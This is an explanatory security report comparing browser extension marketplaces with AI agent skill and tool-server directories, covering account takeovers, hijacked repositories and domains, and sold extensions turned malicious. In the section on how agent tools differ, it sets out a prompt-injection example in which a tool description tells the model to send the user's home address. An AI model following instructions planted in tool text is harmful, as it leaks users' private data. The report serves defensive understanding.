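# Security lessons from browser extension marketplaces for AI agent tool directories

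## How extension stores and agent tool directories work

A browser extension is a small third-party program that runs inside a web browser and changes what the browser does. Ad blockers, password managers and grammar checkers are common examples. People usually get extensions from a browser maker's official catalogue, called a store. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run one. The largest is the Chrome Web Store, which Google launched in 2011 and which also serves users of Edge, Brave and Opera. For *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador collected 366,617 extensions from it between March 2020 and March 2024, and their collection grew by about 106 new extensions a day.

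An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to search a folder, run a command or send an email. Outside companies and individuals now supply many of these tools, and directories list them. Some directories are open indexes that accept every submission, and others are short lists that a company curates. Both kinds, like extension stores, provide users with software from strangers that acts with the user's access.

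OpenAI ran an early catalogue of this kind for ChatGPT plugins from 2023 until April 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes each plugin as a fixed list of requests that ChatGPT could send to the publisher's own server. No plugin code ran on the user's machine, and every plugin had to pass a review before publication. Two formats with fewer built-in limits followed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024, is a common standard that agents use to discover and call external tools. Skills, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2025, are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that community marketplaces for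 skills hold hundreds of thousands of packages.

### An extension from package to removal

Take an imaginary extension called Page Notes, which lets people pin notes to any web page. Its publisher, meaning the person or company whose account controls the listing, writes the code in the ordinary languages of the web. The publisher also writes a manifest, the file in which an extension declares its identity, its contents and the permissions it wants:

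```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Page Notes",
  "version": "1.0",
  "host_permissions": ["<all_urls>"],
  "content_scripts": [
    { "matches": ["<all_urls>"], "js": ["notes.js"] }
  ]
}
```

The `host_permissions` line requests a host permission, which lets the extension read and change pages on named websites or, as here, on all websites. The last entry makes the browser run `notes.js` inside every page the user opens.

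The publisher registers a developer account, uploads the files and supplies screenshots, a description and a statement of privacy practices. Every submission to the Chrome Web Store then goes through automated checks, and Google's *Check on your review status* adds that some also need a manual review, especially those that request sensitive permissions. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* lists new developers, new extensions, dangerous permission requests and large code changes as reasons for a closer look. Most reviews finish within a few days, though some take weeks. Google forbids obfuscated code, which is written to hide how it works, because reviewers cannot easily check it.

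Once the extension passes review, the store lists it and distributes it as a single file, a ZIP archive with an extra header. The header contains a cryptographic signature that lets the browser confirm where the package came from and that nobody has altered it since. A user who clicks the install button sees a summary of the more serious permissions and accepts or declines them together. If the user accepts, the code runs inside their browser from then on. When the publisher uploads a new version, the store reviews it too, and the browser downloads and installs it after that, normally without asking the user.

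The user, the publisher or the store can initiate an extension's removal. Google re-reviews published extensions from time to time and acts on user reports. Publishers typically get 7 to 30 days to fix a minor violation. A more serious one leads to an immediate takedown, which prevents new installations. If the publisher leaves the problem unresolved for several weeks, Chrome disables the installed copies, though users can re-enable them. If the extension is malware, Chrome disables it on every device and users cannot re-enable it. The Extension.js developer guide *Publish to the browser stores* describes similar publishing steps for the Firefox and Edge stores.

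Page Notes needs its broad host permission for an innocent reason, but the same permission also makes abuse possible. An extension with access to all websites can read whatever the user reads there, including webmail, medical records and bank balances, and can record what the user types, including passwords. It can also change a page before the user sees it, for instance by swapping the account number on an invoice or redirecting searches. If it also has the `cookies` permission, it can copy session cookies, the short strings that websites use to recognise browsers that have already logged in. Someone with a copy can often use the account without the password or a second login step. The browser ordinarily prevents extensions from browsing the files on the user's disk or starting other programs.

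### Skills

A skill is a folder. The only file that Agent Skills' *Specification* requires is `SKILL.md`, which opens with a short header and continues in plain prose. A small one for handling PDF files might look like this:

```markdown
---
name: pdf-processing
description: Pulls text and tables out of PDFs. Use for any task with a PDF.
---
Run scripts/extract.py on the file and work from the text it prints.
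If the PDF is on the web, download it first.
```

The header serves as the manifest. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, which takes roughly 100 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). When the model judges a skill relevant to the user's request, the agent reads the rest of `SKILL.md` into its context, the text that the model works from. It opens the other files only when the task needs them. If the instructions are to run `extract.py`, the agent runs it and receives the output. Li and colleagues point out that the script's source code never enters the context, so the model acts on a result without having seen the code that produced it.

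The environment a skill runs in depends on the product. When a developer uses a skill through Anthropic's API, it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same skill runs with the full privileges of the user's account, though users can turn on isolation modes.

Several of the stages that an extension goes through are optional or missing for a skill. The major community marketplaces don't require a security review before publication. A skill's header has no field for a signature. According to Anthropic, if a skill's folder is in the right place on disk, Claude Code loads it at the next session, with no marketplace or install step. The user's approval at installation carries over to later sessions and is tied to the skill's identity, so it also covers later edits to `SKILL.md`. When a marketplace delists a skill, the copies on users' machines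 and in other repositories remain.

### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent over MCP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the AI application, or host, creates one client for each server it uses, and that client handles all messages to and from its server. The full conversation stays with the host, which controls what each server receives.

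A typical exchange starts when the client asks the server for its list of tools. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns a tool named `get_weather`, with a one-line description and a schema for its one text input, a city name or zip code. The host shows this entry to the model. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the tool and fills in the city, the client sends the call, and the server returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, which the model reads before continuing. The protocol lets the model choose and call tools on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

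A local tool server runs on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol project's own tutorial uses a server that reads and writes files, and what the user installs is an entry in a configuration file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
               "/Users/ana/Documents"]
    }
  }
}
```

With this entry, the host starts the server using `npx`, a program that downloads and runs packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The `-y` flag skips the confirmation prompt, and the last line specifies the folder the server may access. The entry doesn't specify a version, so the release that runs can change.

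A directory may never hold the code of the servers it lists. According to Model Context Protocol, the official MCP Registry stores metadata: a server's name, the location of its package (npm, for instance) and instructions for running it. Anthropic's directory of packaged local servers for its Claude desktop application is closer to an extension store. Anthropic reviews the entries, users install them with one click, and updates arrive automatically by default.

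A remote tool server runs on its publisher's machines. If the weather server is remote, the user installs no software and enters only a name and a web address. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that Claude connects to the publisher's server from Anthropic's cloud, even when the user works in the desktop application. A connector is a tool server offered inside an AI product, and usually links to the user's account at another service, such as a calendar or a task tracker. The user signs in to that service and grants specific permissions, called scopes, without giving the AI product a password. The user can withdraw access by disconnecting the connector or revoking the permission at the service.

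Plugins, as the word is now used, combine these forms. A Claude Code plugin is a directory of skills, tool servers, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and other parts that install as one unit. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* describes a marketplace as a catalogue of plugins and where to fetch each one. Installing one plugin can therefore add instructions to the model's context and start a program on the user's machine.

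| Stage | Browser extension | Skill | Local tool server | Remote tool server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package and manifest | Archive with `manifest.json` | Folder with `SKILL.md` | Program, often on a public package registry | None; an address |
| Submission and listing | Publisher uploads all the code | Publisher shares the folder; listing optional | Often a record pointing to the package | A record giving the address |
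| Review | Automated for all, manual for some | Not required at major community marketplaces | Depends on the directory | Depends on the directory; code stays with the publisher |
| Signature | Covers the package | No field for one | Depends on the package format and registry | None on the code |
| Installation | Click in the store | Copy the folder | Configuration entry or one click | Enter the address, often sign in |
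| Permission grant | Declared in the manifest, enforced by the browser | One approval, lasting across sessions | Rights of the user's account | Scopes granted at sign-in |
| Where it runs | In the browser | In the model's context; scripts on the user's machine or in a sandbox | On the user's machine | On the publisher's machines |
| Update | Store reviews, browser installs | New text inherits the old approval | New release, automatic in some directories | Publisher changes the server at will |
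| Removal | Store delists; Chrome can disable copies | Copies survive delisting | User deletes the entry or package | User disconnects |

### Where agent tools differ from extensions

An extension's store description is written for people, and the browser ignores it when executing the code. An agent tool's description can affect what the agent does, because the model reads it when deciding how to act. Suppose the description of `get_weather` included an instruction to look up the user's home address first and send it along with the city. The model would receive that instruction in the same way as the legitimate part of the description, and might follow it.

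In prompt injection, a language model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. Li and colleagues compare this with databases, where a program can send a query and its values through separate channels so that the values are never run as commands. MCP keeps part of this separation because its tools take typed inputs, but a skill keeps none because its whole purpose is to instruct the model. Models also do not execute prose the way browsers execute code, and different models respond differently to the same malicious skill. A reviewer who reads all of `SKILL.md` therefore still does not know everything an agent will do with it.

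A reviewer cannot read the code of a remote tool server, because all of it stays on the publisher's side. For Chrome extensions, the current rule set, Manifest V3, forbids loading code from outside the reviewed package. An extension may still fetch data from elsewhere, but a browser treats data and code differently, whereas a model may treat the text a tool server returns as instructions. A reviewer can call the tools and study the answers, but this only provides evidence about the server on that day and for that account. The Model Context Protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time and to vary with the caller's authorization. There are ordinary reasons for both, such as a new feature or a user with fewer rights. Still, Anthropic warns users of custom connectors that developers may change how a tool behaves without notice.

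The remaining difference is access. An extension has only the permissions in its manifest, and the browser blocks everything else. For skills, Li and colleagues compare the actions a skill declares with the larger set open to the agent, such as file operations, network calls and launching programs. The skill format doesn't require products to confine a skill to the actions it declares, so a skill can direct the agent to do anything in the larger set. The skill's header has an optional `allowed-tools` field that lists the tools a skill may use, but the specification marks it as experimental. Claude Code checks this field when it authorizes tool use, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents does not read it.

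The operating system gives a local server the permissions of the user's account. The file server in the example opens files only in the Documents folder, but that limit is set in the server's own code. A malicious server started the same way could open any file the user can, unless the host or the user had sandboxed it.

Remote servers start with much less access, since they can't directly reach the user's machine and their scopes limit what they can do in the linked account. They can still reach more through the model, because people routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. This is why the Model Context Protocol (2026) project wrote in March that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". A remote weather server has no access to the user's files, but the model that reads its forecast may also be able to use a file server and a command line.

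## Takeover of a publisher's account, release key or repository

Whoever can publish the next version of an extension gets all the access its users have granted. For an outsider, taking over an established listing is a faster way to get that access than submitting a new extension and waiting for people to install it, because browsers update existing copies automatically. Some owners sell their listings, but this section covers owners who lost control unintentionally.

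In the summer of 2017, phishers took over the accounts of several Chrome extension developers. A member of the team behind Copyfish, which reads text out of images, got an email that appeared to come from Google and warned that the store would remove the extension unless it was updated. The team member followed the link and entered the account's password. A few days later, the developer of Web Developer, an extension with more than a million users, fell for a similar email. In both cases, the attackers published a version that inserted advertisements into the pages people visited. Browser makers later required developers to use two-step login, which requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone, in addition to the password. Google announced its rule for Chrome developers in 2018.

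### Cyberhaven, December 2024

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from moving company data to the wrong places. Its Chrome extension can detect, for example, when a user copies files from an important database into an insecure productivity tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024).

On December 24, 2024, a Cyberhaven employee fell for a phishing email sent to the public support address registered for the company's extension. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign*, the attackers claimed that the extension was at risk of removal for policy violations and that the recipient could avoid this by following a link to acknowledge the policies.

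According to Cyberhaven (2024), the link took the employee to Google's own authorization page rather than a fake login page. There, an app named "Privacy Policy Extension" requested access to the employee's Google account. Such pages are part of OAuth, the standard system for granting this kind of access, which connectors also commonly use. The employee followed the usual steps and approved the request, which gave the app permission to publish extensions in the Chrome Web Store.

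The employee's account had two-step login and Google's Advanced Protection, a stricter programme for people at high risk of attack, but neither prevented the takeover. Two-step login checks the identity of the person signing in, and the attacker never had to sign in as the employee. The employee approved the malicious app, which gave the app its own right to act. Cyberhaven reports in its technical account that the employee saw no second-step prompt and that the attacker did not obtain the employee's Google credentials. Ting (2024), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* that the attack did compromise credentials. The technical account is more detailed and fits the attack method better.

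The attacker took a clean earlier version of the extension, changed one file, added another and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4. It passed the store's review. The changed file fetched instructions from a server at a lookalike address, and the added file collected data from whichever website the instructions named. On the machines that Cyberhaven examined, that website was Facebook. If the user was logged in there, the code gathered the user's access token, ID and details of business and advertising accounts, and sent them out with the Facebook cookies. When the user clicked on a page, the code also looked for QR codes, which Cyberhaven believes the attacker wanted to use to get past Facebook's second login step.

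The malicious code was active from 1:32 UTC on December 25 to 2:50 UTC on December 26, a little over 25 hours. Ting writes that the security team detected it at 23:54 UTC on December 25, more than 22 hours in, and removed the package within 60 minutes. Ting does not explain why the stated active period ends about two hours after that, but it may be because some browsers had not yet received the clean replacement, version 24.10.5. The company notified customers at 10:09 UTC on December 26.

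The number of people exposed is less certain. SecurityBrief UK reports that the attack lasted 30 hours and affected over 400,000 users, citing SquareX, a browser security company that had shown the same attack route in a video a week earlier. The 30-hour figure conflicts with Cyberhaven's own times. The 400,000 figure appears to be the extension's whole user base, but only browsers that updated during those 25 hours received the malicious version. Cyberhaven says these belonged to "a portion" of its customers.

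Other developers had approved the same kind of request. In an early notice, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) counted at least 16 compromised extensions with over 600,000 users. By January 2, 2025, its count had reached at least 36 extensions, including Cyberhaven's, with about 2.6 million users. These user totals, too, are better read as the number of people the attack could have reached than as the number who lost data. Cyberhaven concluded that the attackers had not singled it out and were mainly after Facebook advertising accounts.

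### Trust Wallet, December 2025

A year to the day after the Cyberhaven phishing, someone published a malicious version of the browser extension for Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet. This attacker did not need a developer to approve anything. Many publishers upload new versions using a program that connects to the Chrome Web Store's API and authenticates with a stored key or token. Anyone who copies that credential can publish too. According to Extension.js, a token that can publish one extension can publish every extension under the same publisher account.

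Trust Wallet traces the leak to Sha1-Hulud, an attack of November 2025 that spread malicious code through npm packages and hit many companies. It exposed the secrets, meaning stored passwords and keys, that Trust Wallet's developers kept at GitHub, the main site for hosting code. Those secrets opened up the extension's source code and the store's API key. The rest took about a month:

- In December the attacker registered `metrics-trustwallet.com`, an address that could pass for the company's own analytics service. BeyondMachines dates the first malicious requests to it to December 21, before the bad version was out, so these may have been tests.
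- The attacker built version 2.68 from the stolen source code and submitted it with the stolen key. It went live on December 24 at 12:32 UTC, according to Rescana's *Trust Wallet Chrome Extension Supply Chain Attack*.
- On December 25 outside investigators publicly reported that someone was draining wallets. Friendly hackers flooded the attacker's domain with traffic to knock it offline.
- Trust Wallet reissued the clean version 2.67 under the number 2.69 and only then told users to update. It gives 11:00 UTC on December 26 as the end of the danger, roughly 46 hours after publication.

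The malicious code collected passwords, private keys and seed phrases. A seed phrase is a list of words from which anyone can rebuild a wallet's keys. If it is stolen, the owner cannot change it like a password and has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it. Trust Wallet identified 2,520 drained wallets and about $8.5 million in losses, and warned that these figures could change. The attack reached a small fraction of the extension's 1 million listed users, partly because only those who logged in during the two days were at risk. The company promised to reimburse victims and soon had more than 5,000 claims, about twice the number of drained wallets it had identified.

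Trust Wallet has "high confidence" that Sha1-Hulud was the likely source of the leak. Rescana, a security vendor, had medium confidence that an insider was involved but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence. Trust Wallet can see its own logs, but it also has reasons to prefer an outside culprit. There is less doubt about how the upload was published. Trust Wallet required manual internal approval for every release, but the store did not check for it. The store accepted the upload because the key was valid, and published it automatically once it passed review. Chief executive Eowyn Chen described this as "bypassing our standard release checks" in a statement carried by The Hacker News (2025).

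Thieves still go after secrets in repositories, the project folders that developers keep on GitHub, and now do so on a large scale. In October 2026 the security firm Socket reported that attackers had used more than 500 GitHub accounts to plant credential-stealing build instructions in tens of thousands of repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). A month later, another firm, Aikido, described attackers using 4,837 compromised accounts to propose changes to 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Developers keep publishing keys in such repositories, but these figures don't show how many keys were stolen.

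### What two-step login and signed uploads would have stopped

Ting correctly reported that Cyberhaven's code signing keys were safe, but the attacker did not need them. According to Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025), Google automatically signs every extension with a key that the store manages. Anyone who can upload to a publisher's account therefore gets a valid signature.

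Since May 7, 2025, developers have been able to opt in to a check that closes this gap. A developer creates a pair of keys, gives the public one to the store and keeps the private one. The store then rejects any upload not signed with the private key. It repackages uploads that pass the check with its own key, so the extension keeps its ID and Chrome still trusts it. The check covers uploads through both the website and the API. Jebibot (2025) reports in *Uploading CRX via Chrome Web Store API* that, with the option switched on, the store refused an update sent through the API with the message that the item needed a "crx package", the signed format.

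Two-step login would probably have prevented most of the 2017 takeovers, because the attackers would have needed more than a password. However, a phishing page can also ask for the code and pass it on within seconds. Signed uploads would have stopped the attacks more reliably, provided the developer kept the private key somewhere the stolen password gave no access to, and an intruder in the account could not replace the registered public key.

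Cyberhaven's two-step login did not stop the attack. A signing requirement would have stopped it, because the malicious app could upload a package but had no key to sign it. Google introduced the option to require signing four and a half months later.

Signed uploads had been available to Trust Wallet for seven months. Two-step login does not protect against a leaked API key, because the key lets a program publish with nobody present. Signed uploads would have blocked version 2.68 unless the signing key was stored on GitHub beside the API key. Developers who automate their releases are tempted to store it there, and Sha1-Hulud would then have exposed both keys. Trust Wallet mentions only the API key, which suggests that it had not turned on signed uploads.

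### Repositories that anyone can claim

When a publisher loses interest in an extension, the store keeps the account, the package and the key that signs it, so an attacker still has to get into the account to replace them. Many agent directories hold only a link to a GitHub repository or the web address of a server, and they do not control who owns the account names or domains in those links. If an owner renames or deletes an account, or stops paying for a domain, the next person to register the name controls what any remaining links lead to.

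Suppose a developer with the GitHub username `ana-tools` shares a skill in the repository `ana-tools/pdf-processing` and later renames the account `ana-labs`. GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, so directory links still work and nobody has a reason to update them. But the old username is now available to anyone. CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) describes how an attacker can register it and recreate the repository under it. GitHub then stops forwarding visitors, and the directory links deliver the attacker's files. GitHub permanently retires some names that were in heavy use at the time of the change, which helps popular projects more than a skill with a few hundred users.

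In this takeover, the attacker logs in to their own ordinary account, without phishing anyone or stealing a key, so two-step login does not prevent it.

The largest count of exposed skills comes from AIR, a security company that sells a vetted marketplace for agent tools. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, from September 2026, cites the company's earlier work on what it calls SkillJacking, in which 925 skills "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR introduces this result with the words "we showed" and presents it as the second in a series of its own demonstrations. The company names no criminal group, describes no theft, and does not say whether its researchers took over all the repositories or established that they could. The figures, about 145 agents per skill, are therefore best read as a measure of exposure rather than a count of victims.

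In its first demonstration, AIR planted a fake skill in a popular marketplace, promoted it with an Instagram advertisement and, by its own count, reached roughly 26,000 agents. The experiment involved real users, but the skill collected only their email addresses, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. Academic researchers have confirmed the takeover weakness on a smaller scale. They found seven abandoned repositories that they could seize, which together supplied 121 skills. Because one repository can hold many skills, an attacker who claims a single lapsed username can gain control of a whole collection.

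The same problem has reached npm, which distributes many local tool servers. npm's "trusted publishers" feature lets developers avoid the kind of stored key that Trust Wallet lost. The owner of a package names a repository, and automated builds in that repository may then publish the package without a long-lived key. The right to publish therefore depends on who holds the repository's name. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that attackers could have hijacked more than 1,500 packages by reclaiming such names. GitHub, which owns npm, now cancels a package's link to a repository if it is not validated within 48 hours.

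### Tool servers on expired domains

For remote tool servers, the name at risk is usually a domain. OX Security, which sells software security products, examined 15,465 publicly listed tool servers across five registries and found 5,095 distinct hostnames. An OX researcher reports the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a contributed article in The Hacker News that also promotes the company's full report. Some 2.3% of the hostnames (about 117) no longer resolved, meaning that the internet's address system had no working entry for them. An attacker could not register most of these domains, because a server can disappear while its owner keeps the domain. However, six of the hostnames were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

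Six in 5,095 is a low rate, about one in 850, and OX reports no traffic to any of them. OX's commercial interest matters less here than usual, because anyone with the list of hostnames can repeat the test. The small number still matters because a buyer would get so much access for the price of a domain. Any agent that still has the address in its configuration would call the new owner's machine, send it whatever the user's request required, and read the reply into the model's context. The encrypted connection would trigger no warning, because certificate authorities check who controls a domain now, not who controlled it when the user added the server.

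OX also found that 0.45% of hostnames, about 23, ran through consumer tunnelling services, which make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. An attacker could take over one of these servers without taking over its domain, by breaking into the owner's computer, which is probably less well protected than a company's data centre.

Scammers already profit from names that appear only in the text of skills. People who write documentation often make up a web address as a placeholder, and some of these are real domains that anyone can register. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that Manifold Security, another vendor, found such domains in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 agent skills. The domains redirected some visitors to scams and hid this from others. Nothing suggests that the scammers were targeting agents,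 but an agent that treats the example as a real instruction will still visit the site.

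## Extensions sold or turned malicious by their owners

An attacker can gain control of an established extension by buying it, without phishing its developer or stealing a key. Many developers will sell, and after an ordinary transfer the buyer can publish updates as the rightful owner. Some attackers instead publish a useful extension of their own, wait for people to install it, and add malicious code later.

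### The price of an installed base

Most extensions are free, and a popular one takes a lot of upkeep. Hao Nguyen spent at least ten years on ModHeader, which web developers use to change the data their browser exchanges with a site. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) describes how Nguyen tried to earn money from ModHeader's more than 400,000 users. Nguyen added advertisements, but removed them after users protested; they had brought in little money. Nguyen then accepted an offer from Infatica, which pays developers to include code that routes its customers' web traffic through users' browsers. The deal was worth at least $1,500 a month, but bad reviews arrived within days and Nguyen removed that code too.

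A buyer with no reputation to protect can ignore bad reviews, and many developers might sell. In 2021, Nguyen's statistics site, chrome-stats.com, covered more than 150,000 extensions and classed over 100,000 of them as abandoned or more than two years out of date.

Infatica offered $15 to $45 a month per 1,000 active users, or 1.5 to 4.5 cents per user, and looked for extensions with at least 50,000 users. Changelog reproduces a sales pitch telling a developer with 300,000 users to expect $9,000 a day from search traffic for adding eight lines to the manifest. That is 20 to 60 times Infatica's rate per user, but a sales pitch is weak evidence of what any developer received.

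Extensions often sell for little. In *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision*, Amit Agarwal recalls selling an extension he had built in an hour for subscribing to websites in Feedly, a news reader. It had more than 30,000 users when a stranger offered him a four-figure sum for it. The developer of Hover Zoom+ published dozens of approaches from companies, most of which wanted to buy the extension for a few thousand dollars, according to The Sizzle's *Beware of the sharks circling your favourite browser extensions*. John Tuckner, founder of the extension security company Secure Annex, bought Website Blocker for $50, CyberScoop's *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises* reports. But Chipp.in estimates that popular extensions may fetch five or even six figures.

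Agarwal's buyer paid between 3 and 33 cents per user. At Infatica's rates, 30,000 users would bring in $450 to $1,350 a month, so a buyer could recover the price in one month to about two years. Theft can recover it much faster. The wallets drained in the Trust Wallet attack lost an average of about $3,400 each, so a few victims could cover the price of a small extension.

### What stores require at a transfer

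A buyer could cheaply have an hour's worth of code rewritten, so the valuable part is the listing, which a transfer leaves almost unchanged. In a thread started by Aleksei (2022) on Google's forum for extension developers, another developer, Stefan Van Damme, said that a transferred extension keeps its ID, reviews and rating, and that existing users continue to receive updates. The old owner's replies to reviews also stay on the page, according to a second thread, *Transferring Items to new Developer Account Questions*. Installed copies keep the permissions that users granted to the previous owner.

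The seller requests the transfer from Google, whose *Chrome Web Store One Stop Support* form for developers includes the option "I want to transfer my item". Morgaut (2019), who wanted to pass an extension to a colleague, learned from a reply to *I would like to transfert the ownership of a google extension* that Google's staff carried out each transfer by hand. Tuckner's transfer cost $5. Hours after submitting an update, Tuckner could push new code to Website Blocker's users. The code was a harmless prank that redirected one web address to a music video, but it used a permission the extension already had, which could also have redirected a company's login page to a fake one.

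To transfer an Edge extension, Microsoft asks the current owner to email the reason and the details of both accounts. Its staff review the request and ask both parties to confirm. The whole process takes about three weeks. The listing shows the old owner's name until the new owner publishes an update, so even a user who checked it every day would not see the change before the buyer's first update, which could be malicious.

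Microsoft's procedure does not include notifying users, and according to Chipp.in, no browser announces a change of owner. Users could still spot a change by repeatedly checking the developer's details in the Chrome store, and an independent extension called Under New Management automates this check. Tuckner therefore exaggerates slightly in calling it "absolutely impossible" for users to know.

### Extensions that changed hands

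The Great Suspender, an extension with about two million users, saved memory by suspending idle tabs. Its creator, Dean Oemcke, handed it to a new maintainer in June 2020. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) recalls that the announcement mentioned a purchase but did not identify the buyer. The buyer added features that seemed to justify a permission to intercept web requests, and soon afterwards, in October, released version 7.1.8, which loaded a script from an outside server.

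A few users noticed, partly by luck. Unlike most extensions, this one warned users before updating, because an update could lose their suspended tabs. Out of boredom, McConnell looked for a list of changes, found none, and came across users on GitHub who were already suspicious. The release did not match the public source code. Its script was disguised as Open Web Analytics, a legitimate tool, but came from an unrelated domain set up at the time of the update. A user worked this out on November 6, according to *The Great Suspender*, a case history from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source software organisation.

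By November 23, Microsoft Edge was reportedly flagging the extension as malware. The buyer soon released a version that removed the script but kept the new permissions. Most existing copies never received this version, apparently because the malicious one had turned off automatic updates. Google forcibly removed the extension on February 4, 2021, about four months after the malicious release and a month after news outlets covered it. Investigators suspected advertising fraud and feared that the script was also collecting logins, but could not confirm either because the server gave a harmless file to anyone who requested the script directly.

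Other buyers acted sooner. Hugo Xu, tired of maintaining the ad-blocking tools Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender, sold both to an undisclosed group of developers. McConnell writes that Nano Defender immediately began collecting data from its more than 200,000 users. Agarwal's buyer waited a month, then added code that turned links on every page into affiliate links, which pay a commission. Users gave the extension poor reviews, and Google removed it after the press reported on it.

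These extensions can also harm people who never installed them. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reports that malicious code on the website of the health insurer Blue Shield of California came from Page Ruler, an extension on the computer of an employee who had edited the site. Page Ruler had about 400,000 downloads, and its original developer had sold it.

QuickLens, a Chrome extension, searched the contents of the screen with Google Lens. Its developer listed it for sale on ExtensionHub, a marketplace for extensions, on October 11, 2025, two days after publishing it. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that the owner named in the Chrome store had changed on February 1 and that a malicious update followed on February 17. QuickLens then had about 7,000 users. The update kept the search function but removed the security headers that websites send to tell browsers which scripts to block. It also contacted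 an outside server every five minutes for new code to run.

*Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware* (Underhill, 2026) reports that that code searched for cryptocurrency wallets, copied Gmail messages and passwords, and showed a fake Google update that installed malware on Windows. Tuckner's company and a researcher known as monxresearch-sec raised the alarm. Google removed QuickLens and disabled installed copies. ShotBird, a smaller extension from the same developer with 800 users, had also passed to a new owner and turned malicious. It was still in the store when The Hacker News published its report.

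QuickLens was one of 19 extensions in a campaign that the security firm Socket calls Superior. Zanki (2026) described the campaign in August 2026 in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*. Socket believes it began by February 2024, although the malicious versions it found dated from the six months before the report. The attackers bought five of the extensions, including QuickLens, and built the other 14, according to The Hacker News' *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Found With Wallet-Stealing and Crypto-Draining Code* (2026).

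Purchased extensions made up only a quarter of the list, but they included the one with the widest reach, a tool that re-enables right-clicking on sites that block it. CyberInsider reports that it had about 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge. One compromised extension could load 16 malicious modules, including one that emptied cryptocurrency wallets and others that collected seed phrases through imitations of two wallet makers' recovery pages. Google detected and removed the Chrome version, but the Edge version was still live when Socket published its findings. An August 14 update had pointed it to a new control server. Both stores had removed the extensions by September 2, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026).

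LayerX, a browser security vendor, provides the best dates for the gap between sale and attack. It traced eight extensions that it attributes to a single campaign or a shared toolkit. The table lists these eight with the two cases above whose dates are known.

| Extension | Users or installs | Change of owner | Malicious version | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Suspender | 2,000,000 | June 2020 | October 2020 | About 4 months |
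| PaperPanda | 100,000 | Sep 25, 2024 | Oct 11, 2024 | 16 days |
| Vytal | 40,000 | Dec 13, 2024 | Feb 7, 2025 | 56 days |
| CapCut Video Editor & Downloader | 6,000 | Apr 14, 2025 | Aug 26, 2025 | 134 days |
| PhotoExpress Editor | 5,000 | Jul 19, 2025 | Jul 30, 2025 | 11 days |
| SnapConnect | 2,000 | Jul 19, 2025 | Aug 16, 2025 | 28 days |
| Internet Archive Saver | 2,000 | Jul 19, 2025 | Aug 22, 2025 | 34 days |
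| Extension Canva for Chrome | 1,000 | Jul 23, 2025 | Aug 27, 2025 | 35 days |
| InteractiveFics | 3,000 | Sep 21, 2025 | Sep 25, 2025 | 4 days |
| QuickLens | 7,000 | Feb 1, 2026 | Feb 17, 2026 | 16 days |

Four of the eight extensions LayerX identified turned malicious within about a month of being sold. In each case, the attackers registered the domain that would control the extension 2 to 11 days before releasing the malicious version, which suggests they had planned the attack. These extensions came to light because they turned malicious, so they don't show how many sales end harmlessly.

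### Extensions that turned without a known sale

Several of the largest campaigns involve no documented change of owner. Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious extensions, attributes one of them, ShadyPanda, to a group it calls DarkSpectre and links to China. Cybersecurity Help's *DarkSpectre browser extension campaigns compromise over 8.8M users worldwide* reports Koi's figures of 5.6 million users for ShadyPanda and 8.8 million for all of the group's campaigns, including ShadyPanda, over seven years on Chrome, Edge and Firefox. Koi also identified 85 "sleeper" extensions that had seemed harmless for years before malicious updates arrived. One of the group's Edge extensions waited three days before doing anything malicious, probably to get past reviewers.

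In 2025 Koi described another campaign, RedDirection, which involved 18 extensions with 2.3 million users. The extensions, which included emoji keyboards, VPN tools and a colour picker, worked as advertised. According to Digital Watch's *Over 2.3 million users hit by Chrome and Edge extension malware*, they began clean, and later updates added code that tracked users' browsing and hijacked their sessions. This pattern is equally consistent with a publisher who waited before adding malicious code, a secret sale or a stolen account.

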